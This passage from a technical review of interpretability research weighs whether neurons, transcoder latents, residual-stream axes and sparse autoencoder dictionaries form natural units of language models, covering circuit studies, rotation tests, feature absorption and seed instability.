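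Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a method called RelP. For each input, RelP treats the model's nonlinear parts as constants, including the attention pattern and the number by which the model rescales the residual stream. A single calculation can then trace contributions back from the output to every neuron. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums, $g$ and $u$. If $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the product is 6, but the usual calculation credits each sum with 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. RelP uses the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and the researchers tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

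A circuit of about 200 neurons chosen this way had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and SAE latents no longer had an advantage. The model has 458,752 hidden units, so the circuit uses fewer than one in 2,000 of them. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because the researchers counted a neuron twice if it mattered at two positions in the sentence.

This is strong evidence that neurons are natural in the causal sense for this task, but it doesn't show that they match human concepts. One important neuron had high positive values on plural nouns in several languages, which is a fairly clean match, but another had positive values on the English word "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Subject-verb agreement is also a favourable case, because it is a very common choice between two forms.

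In a second experiment, which involved more reasoning, the researchers asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found 257 neurons that substantially affected the answer. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched most of the answers from the capital to the state.

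Templeton and colleagues had used SAE latents to find similar intermediate steps when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet about Kobe Bryant. Arora and colleagues found theirs with neurons, so a dictionary isn't necessary for this. But the 23 neurons were chosen partly for their readability, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

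### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons are already good units, a learned dictionary might rediscover them. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons among the latents of transcoders, sparse networks that reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder's latents can point in any direction, so there is no obvious reason for them to line up with individual neurons.

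The neurons they studied, like those in Llama, multiply two weighted sums, with weights $w^{\text{up}}$ and $w^{\text{gate}}$, so their values can be positive or negative. When a neuron is strongly active, its value is approximately the product of the two sums. It responds most to inputs along $w^{\text{up}} + w^{\text{gate}}$ when the value is positive and along $w^{\text{up}} - w^{\text{gate}}$ when it is negative. These two directions are nearly at right angles, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. On this view, the neuron that responds to "it" and to Russian nouns is two detectors in one neuron.

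They also keep only the few dozen neurons with the largest activations for each token and set the rest to zero, which makes the neurons about as sparse as a transcoder's latents. They cite Ye and colleagues (2025), who found that neurons with a similar threshold could match learned dictionaries on standard interpretability tests.

A transcoder latent $f$ has an encoder direction $e_f$, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction $d_f$, which determines what it writes. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the latent a neuron feature if both directions match those of the same neuron $i$:

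$$\cos\!\big(e_f,\; w^{\text{up}}_i \pm w^{\text{gate}}_i\big) > \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\!\big(d_f,\; \pm w^{\text{down}}_i\big) > \tau .$$

Here $w^{\text{down}}_i$ is the direction in which the neuron writes, and the threshold $\tau$ is usually 0.6 or 0.7. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. Two random directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.6 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

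Neuron features appeared in all 13 public transcoders examined. The table gives some results for layers about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of latents | Share of all latent activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.0% | 56.1% |
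| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.2% | 59.2% |

Neuron features are a minority of the latents but account for most of the activity, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. In the first layers of the models, they account for almost none of the activity. Part of the increase with model size occurs because larger Gemma models have more neurons, while the transcoders all had the same number of latents.

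The shares also depend on how the transcoder was built. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of a different design on the Gemma 3 4B layer in the table. Neuron features made up 25% of the activations in a transcoder with about 32,000 latents and only 12.8% in one with about a million. It is therefore fair to say that neuron features make up most of the activity in the public transcoders, but not in transcoders in general.

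### Do the other latents reflect the model?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the main part of a transcoder that reflects the model it was trained on. Their first evidence comes from pairs of transcoders that differ only in their random starting weights. In the pair with about 32,000 latents each, roughly 9,800 latents in one transcoder had a close match in the other, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In the pair with a million latents each, 22,000 had a match, and 10,500 of these were neuron features. More than 90% of neuron features had a match in both pairs, compared with about 9% of the other latents in the smaller pair and about 1% in the larger one.

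The contrast is striking, but it doesn't show that neurons recur across separately trained models, because both transcoders in a pair learned from the same model and so had the same neurons to find. The numbers also don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. In the largest transcoders, slightly more than half of the recurring latents were not neuron features, and something must explain why they recur.

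How far latents move during training is further evidence. In one design, the encoder directions of neuron features ended up at right angles to their random starting directions, while those of other latents kept a median cosine of 0.48 with theirs. This suggests that training left many of the other latents partly arbitrary. But in a second design, most active latents moved far, whether or not they were neuron features.

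The researchers also tried starting the latents at neuron directions. After training, 92% had an encoder with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. They take this as a sign that ordinary training misses real structure. But it could also mean that the training objective barely constrains where many latents point, in which case latents that stay near neurons are no more informative than those that stay near random directions.

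Their third test compares how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian of a layer is a table that lists how much each output would change for a tiny change in each input. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active latents:

$$J_{\text{transcoder}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}.$$

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this table had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's own table. Using only the neuron features gave the same result, while using only the remaining latents gave about 0.05. In the later layers, keeping the most active neurons, with no transcoder, matched or exceeded the full transcoder.

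This test favours neurons, because the MLP layer's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron. Suppose twenty neurons respond together to one concept. A latent that summarises all twenty could predict what happens when the concept appears, but it would not reproduce their separate responses to tiny changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not compare the effects of larger interventions in this way.

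They did use an intervention to study arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. The public transcoders contained neuron features for these neurons, and removing the contributions of those features reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. For this behaviour at least, the transcoder and the neuron basis identify the same causal units.

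### Where transcoders are still better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than a small number of neurons can. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that this matters less than it seems, because accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the model will make the same predictions. They kept only the most active neurons in MLP layers and corrected the output with a trained table of weights. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the altered and original models, which is zero if the predictions are identical. The corrected neurons produced a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately.

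The researchers trained the correction partly to lower the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reconstruct a layer's output, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training. Without a correction, the selected neurons did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B.

Neurons have a much clearer weakness in detecting specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they found the neuron or latent in the first six layers that best indicated whether the pair was present, and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, that text contained the word pair for 75.6% of the chosen latents and none of the chosen neurons. In Qwen 3 4B, the figures were 21.7% and 0.6%. For an ordinary Qwen transcoder, the figure was only 2.6%, so the latents' advantage depends on how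 the transcoder was trained.

The neurons did contain the information. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the phrase than to one without it. In the same Gemma layers, single neurons had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and groups of eight reached about 0.99. A few neurons together can therefore identify a phrase even though none of them is dedicated to it, as in Elhage and colleagues' small network with five neurons and ten features.

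On broader concepts, neurons did slightly better than transcoders. Across 113 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a passage or recognising code, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.854 in Gemma 3 4B, compared with 0.832 for the best latent. Neurons also matched or exceeded transcoders in the seven other models tested. But the phrase results show that a neuron can score highly on such a task without standing for the concept, so these scores are evidence of how much information a neuron carries about a concept, not of whether the neuron can be labelled with it.

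Labels fit a neuron's weaker activations less well. In another test, a language model saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which of the two units an additional passage had activated. Results for neurons and latents were similar when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when the passages came from the whole range. The same problem limited Network Dissection, which judged image neurons only by their top activations.

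In one case study, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no neuron dedicated to "red". Transcoder latents that each combine two to four neurons represent the colour more cleanly. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence that some polysemanticity is real and that a dictionary can resolve it.

According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), Nick Cammarata proposes in his essay *Neural networks are already clean* (2026) that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across related patterns. If so, a broader description of the neuron might cover examples that seem unrelated at first. This may be true of some neurons, but it does not explain why one would need several neurons to identify a phrase.

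### Groups of neurons that work together

Researchers found the addition and agreement circuits by studying tasks they had chosen in advance. Shilov and colleagues instead searched ten million passages of ordinary text for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses repeatedly. For each passage, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most influenced the next word. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting network into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

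They tested the communities on ten million other passages. Removing a community and removing almost all the MLP neurons in the tested layers each had to change the model's prediction substantially. But keeping the community while removing nearly everything else in those layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged.

One community of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that start with a vowel more likely after "an". Those six layers contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, along with four neurons that influence a wide range of passages, gave only 0.053.

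Removing any one of the six neurons had little effect. Even without the neuron that was most effective on its own, the others compensated almost fully. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that none of them is important. In a community that copies words from earlier in the text, however, removing a single neuron raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

For 10.3% of the test passages, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with about 3% for random groups of neurons. A community that passes in a layer accounts for what that layer contributes, which may be only a small part of the whole computation. For 3.3% of passages, a single community accounted for the contributions of at least twelve layers.

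These figures don't measure the share of the model's behaviour that a few neurons could explain, because the method will miss many real groups. It covers only the final position in each passage and assigns each neuron to a single community at a time. It also can't count a passage as explained if the model still makes the same prediction without the layers under test. But many of the behaviours it found are simple. A language model that classified the communities assigned 31.3% of the explained passages to common phrases such as "make up", and only 2.9% to retrieval and computation.

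The results are better evidence for small groups of neurons as units than for single neurons. Shilov and colleagues suggest that some communities of neurons may repeatedly strengthen one or two shared directions in the residual stream. If so, naming those directions might describe the computation better than listing the neurons that write to them.

### The rotation test

Other researchers have studied whether even the coordinates of the residual stream carry more meaning than other axes, although the architecture gives almost no reason to prefer them. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models from six families. They gave the models 627 sentences and averaged each coordinate's value over the tokens of each sentence. They then compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with each of the others, including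 a second copy of Pythia-160M trained from different random starting weights.

For each coordinate $j$ in one model, they used some of the sentences to find its best match $i(j)$, the coordinate in the other model with the strongest correlation, whether positive or negative. They then calculated the average correlation on sentences that had played no part in the matching:

$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} \big|\, r\big(X_{i(j)},\, Y_j\big) \big| .$$

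Here $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations, $d$ is the number of coordinates in $Y$, and $r$ is the correlation. Strictly, the researchers fixed the sign of each match in advance instead of taking absolute values, so a match that reversed on the new sentences would lower the score. They then applied a random rotation to $X$, found new matches and recalculated the score. Rotation preserves all distances between sentences, so if the original axes were arbitrary, the score should not change on average.

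The average score was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 for random ones. The original axes scored slightly higher in all 12 comparisons. The two copies of Pythia-160M had the highest score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as in the other pairs.

de Varda and colleagues also tried to match the models' coordinates to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, made in two earlier experiments. They used small regions of the brain's language areas, called voxels, in place of the second model's coordinates. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, which are falls of about 17% and 27%. All 12 models showed a fall in both. The correlations are very low partly because the scans are noisy: even among the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in different sessions had average correlations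 of only about 0.09 and 0.13.

Finally, they looked for single coordinates that tracked linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The original axes again did better on average for every type of property, by 0.018 to 0.054, although a few models showed no advantage on some types.

### How much a small, consistent effect shows

These results are consistent enough that the axes of the residual stream are unlikely to be entirely arbitrary. The 12 comparisons between models are not independent, since all of them include Pythia-160M, but the brain data and the linguistic properties show an effect in the same direction. The effect is small, however. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that one quantity predicts in another, so the difference between correlations of 0.27 and 0.25 is about one percentage point of variance.

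An average also doesn't show how the alignment is distributed. Every coordinate might be slightly better than a random direction, or a few might be much better while the rest are arbitrary, which matters a lot to someone studying individual coordinates. Some evidence suggests that the alignment is concentrated. When the researchers trained linear classifiers to detect the linguistic properties, the classifiers' weights fell on fewer coordinates with the original axes than with random ones in every model.

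de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the highest possible score. For the linguistic properties, the best rotations reached average correlations of between about 0.59 and 0.78, far above the original axes. They call the axes "partially canonical" for this reason. A single rotation could do almost equally well on all the properties at once.

That ceiling is easier for a rotation to reach than it sounds, though, because the tasks involve only 23 labels and ratings, while the models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A rotation can point one axis at each property and the remaining axes anywhere. If a model represents the properties linearly, some rotation of this kind will score well, even if its axes suit no other property. The brain data are a harder test because there are many more voxels than properties. In a version of the test that used all the language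 voxels, the original axes scored 0.044 and 0.047 in the two experiments, random axes 0.037 and 0.036, and the best rotations 0.057 and 0.067. In both experiments, the original axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation.

de Varda and colleagues took their method from Khosla and colleagues (2026), who had applied it to vision and hearing. By their account, Khosla and colleagues found that the original axes of artificial networks and of sensory areas in the brain agree with one another better than rotated axes do, and come much closer to the best rotation than those of language models. One possible explanation is that language requires a model to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes, from word endings to reasoning. But units in vision networks often have their own nonlinearities, which residual-stream coordinates lack, so the difference may have as much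 to do with architecture as with language.

This also limits what we can conclude about neurons in the strict sense from the rotation test. Even if the effect is weak in the residual stream, it could be much stronger in the hidden units of an MLP layer, which de Varda and colleagues did not test.

### Why residual-stream axes might matter

The preference for particular axes in the residual stream seems to develop mainly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models of five sizes at 29 stages of training. The original axes' average advantage over random ones was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and rose to 0.014 by the end.

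The main suspected cause is Adam, the optimiser that may also cause the residual stream's extreme values. Adam scales each weight's update separately, which favours particular axes. On the first step, it keeps the sign of each update but makes them all about the same size. If plain gradient descent would change two weights by amounts proportional to (3, 1), Adam's first step would be proportional to (1, 1).

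If we describe the same two weights along axes turned by 45 degrees, the change gradient descent would make becomes (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step becomes (1, −1). Converted back to the original axes, Adam's step is (1.41, 0), so Adam now changes only the first weight, whereas gradient descent would make the same change as before.

Adam could explain how axes come to matter within one model, but not why axes in independently trained models should represent similar things. de Varda and colleagues suggest that this similarity comes from MLP neurons. According to a theory by Yamins and Nayebi, networks trained on the same hard tasks should converge on similar units if each unit has its own nonlinearity. Adam also separately adjusts each weight that connects an MLP neuron to a residual-stream coordinate. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it could respond to the same things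 they do, and similar neurons in two models would then produce similar coordinates. Nobody has yet tested this explanation, which predicts that the coordinates with the best matches in other models depend on unusually few MLP neurons.

### Training networks to have cleaner neurons

If ordinary training can make some axes more meaningful by accident, researchers might be able to design training that does so deliberately. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues train transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons uses many of those connections, so the constraint favors keeping each concept in a small number of neurons.

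Bricken and colleagues had limited how many neurons could be active at once, but the neurons remained polysemantic. Limiting the number of connections addresses polysemanticity more directly, because a neuron usually needs more connections for each additional thing it responds to.

Some developers already make models sparser for other reasons. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many small MLP layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their phrase test on one such model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The strongest example contained the right phrase for 20.1% of the chosen neurons in these small layers, compared with less than 1% in the two ordinary models. This result suggests that how natural neurons are as units depends on the network's design, though it comes from a single model, which also had the advantage of more neurons.

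Weight-sparse transformers are evidence that training can make neurons natural, but they don't show that neurons are natural in models trained in the usual way. The small circuits found in them are easy to understand, but may misdescribe how the whole network works even when they give the right answers on the test examples. Researchers find these circuits by removing everything that seems unnecessary and checking that the rest still gives the right answers. Suppose three neurons contribute 2, 3 and −3 to the model's score for the right answer. A circuit with only the first neuron gives the same total, but it leaves out two neurons that were active and might not cancel on other inputs.

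The same worry applies to circuits in ordinary models, including the one for subject-verb agreement. Faithfulness, as Arora and colleagues define it, is a ratio of averages. A circuit that produces 1.5 times the right effect on half of the sentences and 0.5 times on the other half can therefore have a perfect score of 1, although its effect is the wrong size on every sentence. Completeness can reveal some of these failures, because the completeness score rises when neurons outside the circuit can produce the behaviour by themselves. Changing one proposed step inside the full model is a stronger check, as when suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state.

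## Whether there is one right dictionary

If SAE latents were the model's own units, two SAEs trained on the same layer should find the same ones. A larger dictionary could add units that a smaller one missed, but it should keep the units the smaller one found. Changing the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, should change only the order of the latents. The recovery theorems imply the same wherever their conditions hold. Researchers have compared dictionaries of many sizes and seeds and found only partial agreement.

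### Why sparsity rewards compounds

The training objective gives one reason to expect disagreement. Take the layer that stores three features in two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart, and add a fourth direction to the dictionary, equal to the sum of the first two:

$$d_4 = d_1 + d_2 = \left(\tfrac12,\ 0.87\right).$$

This direction also has length one, so an SAE could learn it. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the state equals $d_4$, and the dictionary can describe it in two ways. The sum of the activations is their L1 norm.

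| Description of the state (0.5, 0.87) | Active latents | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| $d_4$ | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions rebuild the state perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. A simple encoder can produce it by computing

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2\,d_i\cdot x - 1)$$

for each latent. When feature 1 is present alone, latent 1 has an activation of 1 and the others are silent. When features 1 and 2 are both present, latents 1 and 2 fall silent and latent 4 has an activation of 1. Someone studying latent 1 would conclude that it detects feature 1, but it misses every input that also contains feature 2.

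The L1 penalty falls less for features at right angles, from 2 to about 1.41. An SAE that limits the number of active latents also benefits, as with the giraffe latent in Bushnaq's thought experiment.

The two features don't have to be related. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, they still occur together in one input in 10,000. Such a pair is too rare to be the best use of a latent in a small dictionary, but perhaps not in a very large one, so compounds should become more common as dictionaries grow.

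*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each coloured shape, with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

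### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness with a method called SAE stitching, mainly on eight SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

The method adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and the researchers call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates existing information. The researchers call it a reconstruction latent and swap it for its counterparts in the smaller SAE. Because there are too many combinations to test, they classified latents by cosine similarity to the nearest direction in the smaller dictionary. For GPT-2,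 they counted a latent as novel if the similarity was below 0.7.

By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary had no close counterpart in the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text where this latent was active than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE therefore seems to have missed the phrase altogether instead of describing it more coarsely.

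This shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, which is not very surprising when the smallest has only as many latents as the layer has dimensions. A single true list of features could still exist if larger dictionaries kept adding to it until it was complete. But some of the larger SAEs' reconstruction latents each resembled several latents in a smaller SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

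### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether large dictionaries contain compounds by training SAEs, which they call meta-SAEs, on the directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. One meta-SAE represented the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary using 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active for each direction.

One latent in the original dictionary represents Albert Einstein. Its meta-latents include science and scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. To test such decompositions, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

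The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from an ordinary SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The separate units of a small dictionary thus reappear as parts of the units in a large one.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries are not atomic, but it doesn't show that they are only compounds. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions it described. The rest of the Einstein direction could be specific to Einstein, and a genuine Einstein feature might lie close to related features. The meta-latents may not be atomic either, since a meta-SAE is also trained with a sparsity objective. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify canonical units, and that they studied only two models and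 no very large SAEs.

### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary often splits one latent into several more specific ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it became three latents, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This kind of splitting does little harm, because the specific latents together still cover the general concept.

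*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a more troublesome variant. The paper examines how latents in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B track the first letters of words. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could name the word's first letter. A latent for "short" activated instead.

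The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount along the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, which showed that the "short" latent had absorbed part of the main latent.

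This happens because every occurrence of "short" is also a word that starts with S, so the two features form a hierarchy. Suppose the model represents "short" along $h$ and "starts with S" along $s$, where $h$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The state for "short" is then $s + h$, and the state for any other word that starts with S contains $s$ but not $h$.

If each feature has its own latent, "short" activates two latents and has an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along $(s+h)/\sqrt2$, it can reconstruct the state alone, with a penalty of about 1.41. The general latent stays off on "short" if its encoder direction is $s - h$, which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

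In the example with four directions, the compound needed an extra latent because features 1 and 2 also occurred separately. Absorption doesn't need an extra latent, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". The dictionary never has to represent $h$ by itself, so the compound can take its place. Absorption can therefore lower the loss even when the dictionary has no spare latents.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features at right angles and an SAE with four latents. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only with the first, the first feature's latent did not activate on inputs where both were present, so it missed one in five of the inputs that contained the first feature.

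This toy model has one right dictionary, because the researchers built its data from four known directions. Every feature was linear and sparse, and the SAE still failed to find the dictionary. This failure is consistent with the recovery theorems, which require features to occur in more varied combinations. So absorption is strong evidence against treating an SAE's latents as the model's units, but it isn't evidence that a model has no such units.

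In real language models, absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active latents. The measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. The tests covered only first letters and excluded the last layers of Gemma. Spelling produces an unusually strict hierarchy, so the rates may differ for other concepts.

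Absorption is easy to overlook because researchers usually interpret a latent from text on which it is active. In that text they can find cases where the latent responds to the wrong things, but not cases where it should have been active and wasn't.

### Changing the random seed

Dictionaries of different sizes could differ because they capture different levels of detail, but this explanation is harder to apply to dictionaries that have the same size and training data and differ only in random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using identical data in the same order and varying only the starting weights.

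To compare two SAEs, the researchers paired each latent in one with a unique latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoder and decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. When the researchers trained nine, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. Overlap rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew, whereas we would expect it to rise with dictionary size if larger dictionaries were converging on a complete list.

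Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (0.87 out of 1). The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss latents that people would find meaningful.

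The size of the effect depends on the type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to changes of seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared, but those studies used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of activations. The 30% figure therefore shouldn't be generalized to all SAEs.

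### A stable core

One reply is that the latents that recur across SAEs may be the real ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated the probability that another SAE would contain a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7, and the average was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

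They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Stable latents more often represented phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, while unstable ones more often responded to punctuation or fragments of words. They then removed latents of each kind from the reconstruction, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are less active. Removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's prediction of the next word.

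As a group, the unstable latents had directions that occupied fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents, and roughly the same part of the space in every SAE. SAEs trained from different seeds seem to learn the same region but with different axes, much as any pair of perpendicular axes can describe a flat surface. If so, the region as a whole is a better candidate for a natural unit than any latent in it.

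Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs and built new dictionaries from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much of the variance as ordinary SAEs. At least for this small model, then, a dictionary can be made more reproducible with little loss of accuracy.

These results weaken the claim that random seeds make dictionaries arbitrary, but stability doesn't show that a latent is atomic or complete. Every run uses the same sparsity objective, which could produce the same compound latents and the same gaps each time. A "starts with S" latent that never fires on "short" in any run would still count as stable. Researchers have an additional check for the neuron features that recurred across transcoders, because they can compare these with actual neurons in the model.

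### Atomic interpretable units

In Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, the standard is a close match between latents and concepts. Their framework of atomic interpretable units has five requirements:

- each concept has only one latent;
- every concept has a latent;
- each latent represents one concept;
- no latent is unused;
- only a few latents are active on any input.

Leask and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries with one another, whereas these requirements apply within a single dictionary.

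The main addition is a way of weighting latents. Evaluations usually give each latent equal weight, but a few of them account for much of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)},$$

and rank latents by their average dominance. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for 7.8% of the activation on a typical input, although the dictionaries had thousands of latents.

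Zhang and Wang adapted the usual automated test to check whether a latent represents one concept. They gave a language model the latent's description and three passages, on which the latent had low, medium and high activation, and asked it to order the passages by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The model succeeded 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

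This difference is small and was not significant for two of the seven SAE types. It persisted on average when the researchers compared latents with similar frequencies, and in a smaller test with different language models as judges. Dominance measures only a latent's share of the SAE's activation, although Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as those that contribute most to the model's computation. A latent with a small share could still have a large effect on the output, as the Los Angeles Lakers latent did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

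Dominant latents also tended to have more near-duplicates, meaning other latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 with theirs. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these pairs show what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which two latents write in nearly the same direction but respond to different contexts.

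In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way. Their activity alone doesn't show whether they are separate units that happen to have similar effects or one unit that the SAE has divided by context.

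The framework can show where a dictionary falls short of a one-to-one match, but it can't identify the right dictionary. Its requirements depend on a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that they have no verified set for a real language model.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Leask and colleagues credit the example of coloured shapes to Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on SAEs. Smith accepts that networks represent many concepts as directions, but he argues against the much stronger hypothesis that a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each with a meaning that people can understand in isolation. He calls this the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the model.

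His first objection is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" covers many breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. A bigger dictionary doesn't settle this, because with enough latents an SAE could assign a separate one to every training example, which would be perfectly sparse but explain nothing.

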